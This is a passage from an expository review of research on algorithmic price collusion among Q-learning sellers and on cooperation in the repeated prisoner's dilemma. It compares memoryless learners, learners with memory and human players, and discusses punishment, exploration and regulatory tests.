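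Suppose the two sellers are identical, strictly myopic (γ = 0), and always charge the price with the higher estimate. If both charge 2, each seller's estimate for that price settles at 1. If both charge 0.5, the estimate for that price settles at 0.625. In either case, the estimate for the other price stays frozen at whatever lower value it had, so either price can last forever, depending on the starting estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza find that high prices can also survive some ε-greedy exploration. Solving their small-step equations for these profits gives a limit of about ε = 0.27.

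Counterfactual updating removes the high-price outcome. Suppose two sellers with α = 0.1 both charge 2, and each estimates that this price earns 1 and that the lower price, 0.5, earns 0.8. After every round, each learns that charging 0.5 would have earned 1.25. After six rounds the lower price has the higher estimate, and both sellers switch. From then on, they learn each round that charging 2 would have earned nothing, so their estimate for that price falls towards zero and they never switch back.

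Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found the same contrast in a larger simulated market, which Banchio and Mantegazza describe. Two firms with a cost of 2 per unit chose among 100 prices between 0.01 and 10, and all buyers went to the cheaper firm. The only equilibrium prices were the two lowest above cost, about 2.03 and 2.13. If both firms charged 10, each earned 4, and a firm that cut its price by one step would have earned about 7.9. Even so, firms that updated only the price they had charged ended up charging well above the equilibrium prices, while firms that updated every price ended up competing. Banchio and Mantegazza's result on equal learning rates extends to this market, although no price is dominant in it.

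It is less clear how often these conditions hold outside simulations. Memoryless sellers stop cooperating when they revise their prices at different times. Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that this kind of high pricing is unlikely in retail markets, where stock levels and customer traffic trigger price changes at irregular times. It is more likely in repeated auctions, because all the bids arrive together.

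### Is it collusion if nobody punishes?

In the usual economic account of collusion, each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Memoryless sellers cannot retaliate, so economists disagree about what to call their high prices.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) argued that high prices are not enough evidence of collusion, because badly designed algorithms may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. They therefore checked whether their sellers had learned to punish price cuts. Each seller remembered both firms' last prices and had a discount factor of 0.95, so it was neither memoryless nor myopic. When the experimenters forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the old level.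 In a summary for general readers, *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion*, Denicolò and Calvano (2019) present this as evidence that fairly simple algorithms learn sophisticated collusive strategies by trial and error.

The results of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes seemed to point to a learning failure instead. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that the difference came from exploration, which was random in the earlier pricing studies and mechanical in the study by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. They maintained that sellers that update one price at a time do learn to collude when exploration is random. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used the term "spurious collusion" for high prices that arise even where collusion is impossible by design or could not be an equilibrium. High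 prices among memoryless learners fit that description. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a study of how Q-learning firms lock in high prices, adopts the distinction between genuine and spurious collusion and classes one of its main results as spurious.

Banchio and Mantegazza disagree. They count the memoryless case as a form of collusion because its outcomes look just like those of a market where sellers observe each other imperfectly and punish suspected cheating. Buyers pay the same high price in either case. The distinction still matters to a regulator choosing a remedy. Better information about forgone profits ends the memoryless kind, because undercutting would earn more in the current round. It would do much less where rivals retaliate, since sellers there would be right not to undercut.

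A regulator may be unable to tell the two apart from market data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) therefore defines non-collusion by results rather than by what the algorithm was built to do. Its test uses regret, roughly the extra profit a seller could have made by charging other prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In the two-price example, when both sellers charge 2, each forgoes 0.25 in profit a round. By that measure their pricing looks collusive, although neither has a strategy for punishing the other.

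The firms that deploy these algorithms may also influence the outcome. Compte lets each firm add a fixed bias to its learner's estimates, so that the learner favours cooperation by a chosen amount. A firm whose learner always cooperated would be easy to exploit, but a moderate bias helps a pair of learners return to cooperation after a disorganised phase. In several of Compte's simulated games, firms that choose their biases independently and selfishly cooperate more than ordinary Q-learners do. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) likewise studies the choice of algorithm as a game between designers. If designers choose an algorithm because it keeps prices high, "learning failure" does not fully describe the outcome, even when the algorithm has no memory.

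### Do sellers with memory really punish?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question the punishment account even for sellers that could punish. They trained 1,024 pairs in Calvano and colleagues' market, with 15 possible prices and so 225 possible pairs of last prices. After they switched off learning and exploration, average prices were about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A forced price cut had the familiar effect. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the old pattern of prices returned in 98% of them.

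A forced price increase had much the same effect as a price cut. The rival cut its price, even though the first seller had just moved towards the monopoly price, and then both returned to their earlier prices. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this response. In nine pairs out of ten, the two sellers' learned rules led back to the same prices from all 225 starting points, so the return after a price cut did not depend on which seller had changed its price or how.

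That test alone cannot rule out punishment. Win-stay lose-shift also leads two players back to mutual cooperation from every history, yet it can deter cheating. A better test is whether cheating is profitable. Undercutting once and then returning to the old rule lost money in 92% of the pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would expect. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the most profitable long-run plan against each partner's fixed rule, and following that plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller had a better plan. The average gain was smaller, at 10.4%, in five further pairs trained until their behaviour was stable.

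The learned rules also failed with other partners. When sellers from different training runs met, with learning still off, the average price fell to about 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The experimenters also paired sellers with a fixed opponent that cooperated until the first price cut and then charged the competitive price forever, and 77% of the sellers undercut it within four periods. A seller that had learned a general rule about retaliation should have done better in both tests.

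The 17.5% gain requires a seller to know its partner's whole rule and the partner to stop learning. No Q-learner could calculate this gain, but it shows that retaliation deterred only simple deviations. The sellers kept their prices high partly because exploration had faded before they could learn what a better course of action would earn, which is also why memoryless learners keep theirs high.

Other recent work still relies on the punishment account. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats trained Q-learners as following a penal code, with a collusive path and a punishment path for each player who leaves it, and aims to break up that structure. Its evidence is the 2020 experiment that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reinterpret. Conjeaud and colleagues also treat the drop and return of prices as a sign of punishment. In their simulations, sellers that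 could see a rival's current price kept colluding even when they revised their prices at independent times. Under the same conditions, sellers that saw only the rival's average price since their own last revision hardly colluded. Whether or not the mechanism is punishment, it evidently depends on up-to-date information about the rival, which memoryless learners never use.

Evidence from real markets cannot yet settle whether the findings carry over to pricing algorithms. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) cites research that links pricing algorithms to higher margins at German petrol stations, and common rental-pricing software to higher rents in the United States. These links are a reason for concern about prices, but they don't show what the software had learned or whether it learned through a method like Q-learning.

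### Why myopic models fail for pairs of people

Rapoport and Chammah had people play a prisoner's dilemma 300 times against the same opponent, without telling them how many rounds there would be. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −10. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) reports that the players cooperated about 30% of the time in rounds 51 to 100 and more than 50% of the time in the last 50 rounds. Simple learning models without foresight predict that cooperation will fall.

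The formulas for myopic Q-learners imply that this game is unfavourable to cooperation. After a long period of mutual defection, one joint cooperation makes cooperating look better only if α is above 9/11, or about 0.82. Once a pair is cooperating, one lone defection makes defecting look better if α is above 2/11, or about 0.18. In the small-step limit, slower ε-greedy learners could sustain cooperation only if they explored at a rate below about 0.1 and started with high estimates. Rapoport and Chammah's players, by contrast, started with little cooperation and built it up within a few hundred rounds.

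Danieli repeated the experiment in 2000, with players in groups of four. Cooperation reached 65% in the last 50 rounds when each player kept the same partner, but only 15% when the experimenter reshuffled partners after every round. Erev and Roth attribute the difference to reciprocation and to players teaching each other to cooperate, both of which work poorly when partners keep changing. Reshuffling would also disrupt two Q-learners whose estimates happened to rise and fall together, so the drop alone does not prove that people reciprocate. But with these payoffs, such learners would have cooperated very little even with a fixed partner.

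People also explore differently. A learner that sees only the payoffs it receives tends to abandon an option after a few bad results, so it never finds out if that option improves. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, and a long-term defector's frozen Q(C) is an example. Erev and Roth report that people show the effect much more weakly than the models do, apparently because they explore more when they expect the information to be useful later. They still find that myopic models describe people well in games with many players, where one person's choice hardly affects the others, and in several two-player games where the players' interests are opposed.

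### People and Q-learners in the same games

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people directly with Q-learners. The Q-learners had memory and foresight, so the results do not test myopic, memoryless learning. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set to 32, 40 or 48. The discount factor took four values and, for people, was the probability that the game continued for another round.

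The algorithms in the main simulations remembered one round, had α = 0.15, and explored less over time until they stopped exploring. Each pair trained until neither learner's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or until it had played a billion rounds, and then played 1,000 rounds without learning. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs for each game. They took human data for eight of the twelve games from earlier laboratory experiments and recruited 240 participants for the other four. Participants played up to about 15 repeated games, changing partners after each one. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, first for people and then for algorithms.

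| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 0 | 21, 0 | 45, 3 |
| 0.75 | 19, 0 | 60, 0.4 | 68, 31 |
| 0.9 | 36, 9 | 80, 39 | 89, 66 |
| 0.95 | 52, 38 | 83, 55 | 88, 60 |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at R = 40 with a discount factor of 0.75, where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. People cooperated 60% of the time in that game, but the algorithms almost never did. The comparison favors the algorithms in one way, because it excludes their long training but includes people's early mistakes.

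More exploration had mixed effects. When Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of random trials of each action after each history from 20 to 1,000, the algorithms cooperated more than people in the two most favourable games, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. At R = 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, the algorithms' cooperation fell from 39% to about 20%. The researchers also changed the algorithms' partners within groups of ten, as in the laboratory. Cooperation then stayed below 10% except at R = 40 and R = 48 with the highest discount factor, so different matching rules don't fully explain the gap between algorithms and people.

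People and the algorithms also cooperated in different ways. In the four games with the higher values of both R and the discount factor, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their close variants accounted for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. The algorithms sometimes learned tit-for-tat, but with fixed partners they hardly ever learned grim trigger. They often learned win-stay lose-shift, which people did not use in these games, or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift.

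A player using win-shift lose-shift cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. Two such players therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The strategy became so common at R = 48 that raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered the algorithms' cooperation from 66% to 60%.

Either player could gain by departing from this pattern. When the opponent is about to cooperate, defecting earns 50 instead of 48, and both players defect in the next round either way. The algorithms miss this gain because they rely on an outdated estimate. They reach the pattern from constant defection, much as Bertrand and colleagues' learners did. If their estimate of what follows a lone defection still dates from that period, cooperating looks better than it is. Algorithms with memory and foresight can therefore still make the kind of error that leads myopic learners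 to cooperate.

Heavy exploration corrects some of these errors and makes win-stay lose-shift more common where the payoffs support it. But at R = 32 and a discount factor of 0.95, 92% of the heavily exploring algorithms learned to always defect. According to the formula for its stability, win-stay lose-shift is not an equilibrium at R = 32 for any discount factor, because a defector gains 18 at once and loses only 7 in the next round. Kasberger and colleagues find the result surprising because they take win-stay lose-shift to be an equilibrium at these values.

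People cooperate more than Q-learners, but the same games tend to encourage cooperation in both. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated Q-learners with one round of memory and found that their cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8 with those in a large collection of laboratory results. Q-learners are therefore a reasonable guide to which games favour cooperation, but the correlation could be this high even if people and Q-learners cooperated at very different rates and used quite different strategies.

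### Learning from whole games, or against a target

People may still learn from their own rewards, but over longer stretches of play. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder assume that experience changes only how a person plays the first round of a new repeated game. After that round, simulated players follow fixed habits. They nearly always repeat mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and if one cooperated and the other defected, each cooperates next with a probability of about one third. A player's total payoff from the game makes them more or less likely to start the next one the same way.

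The researchers tested this model on 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 participants. It predicted average cooperation in sessions it had not been fitted to at least as well as more complicated methods. Letting players learn after every type of history did not noticeably improve the predictions. In this model, cooperating in the first round can raise a player's total payoff through the partner's later responses, a benefit that a myopic Q-learner would miss.

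In aspiration models, players can also reach cooperation by learning only from their own rewards. Each player compares a payoff with a target rather than with an estimate for the other action. In Bush–Mosteller learning with a target, a player becomes more likely to repeat an action after a payoff above the target and less likely to repeat it after a payoff below. If the target in the standard game is 2, mutual cooperation gives both players 3, so both tend to repeat it. Mutual defection gives both 1, so both become more willing to switch. If only one defects, the cooperator gets 0 and is likely to start defecting, which leaves both below the target again. Karandikar and colleagues (1998) let the target adjust to past payoffs, and Banchio and Mantegazza note that the resulting cooperation resembles what they found with Q-learners. In both kinds of model, joint defection can push the two players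 back towards cooperation at the same time. But it stops having this effect on a Q-learner once its Q(C) has fallen below 1, whereas a player with a fixed target of 2 would still become less likely to defect after each mutual defection.
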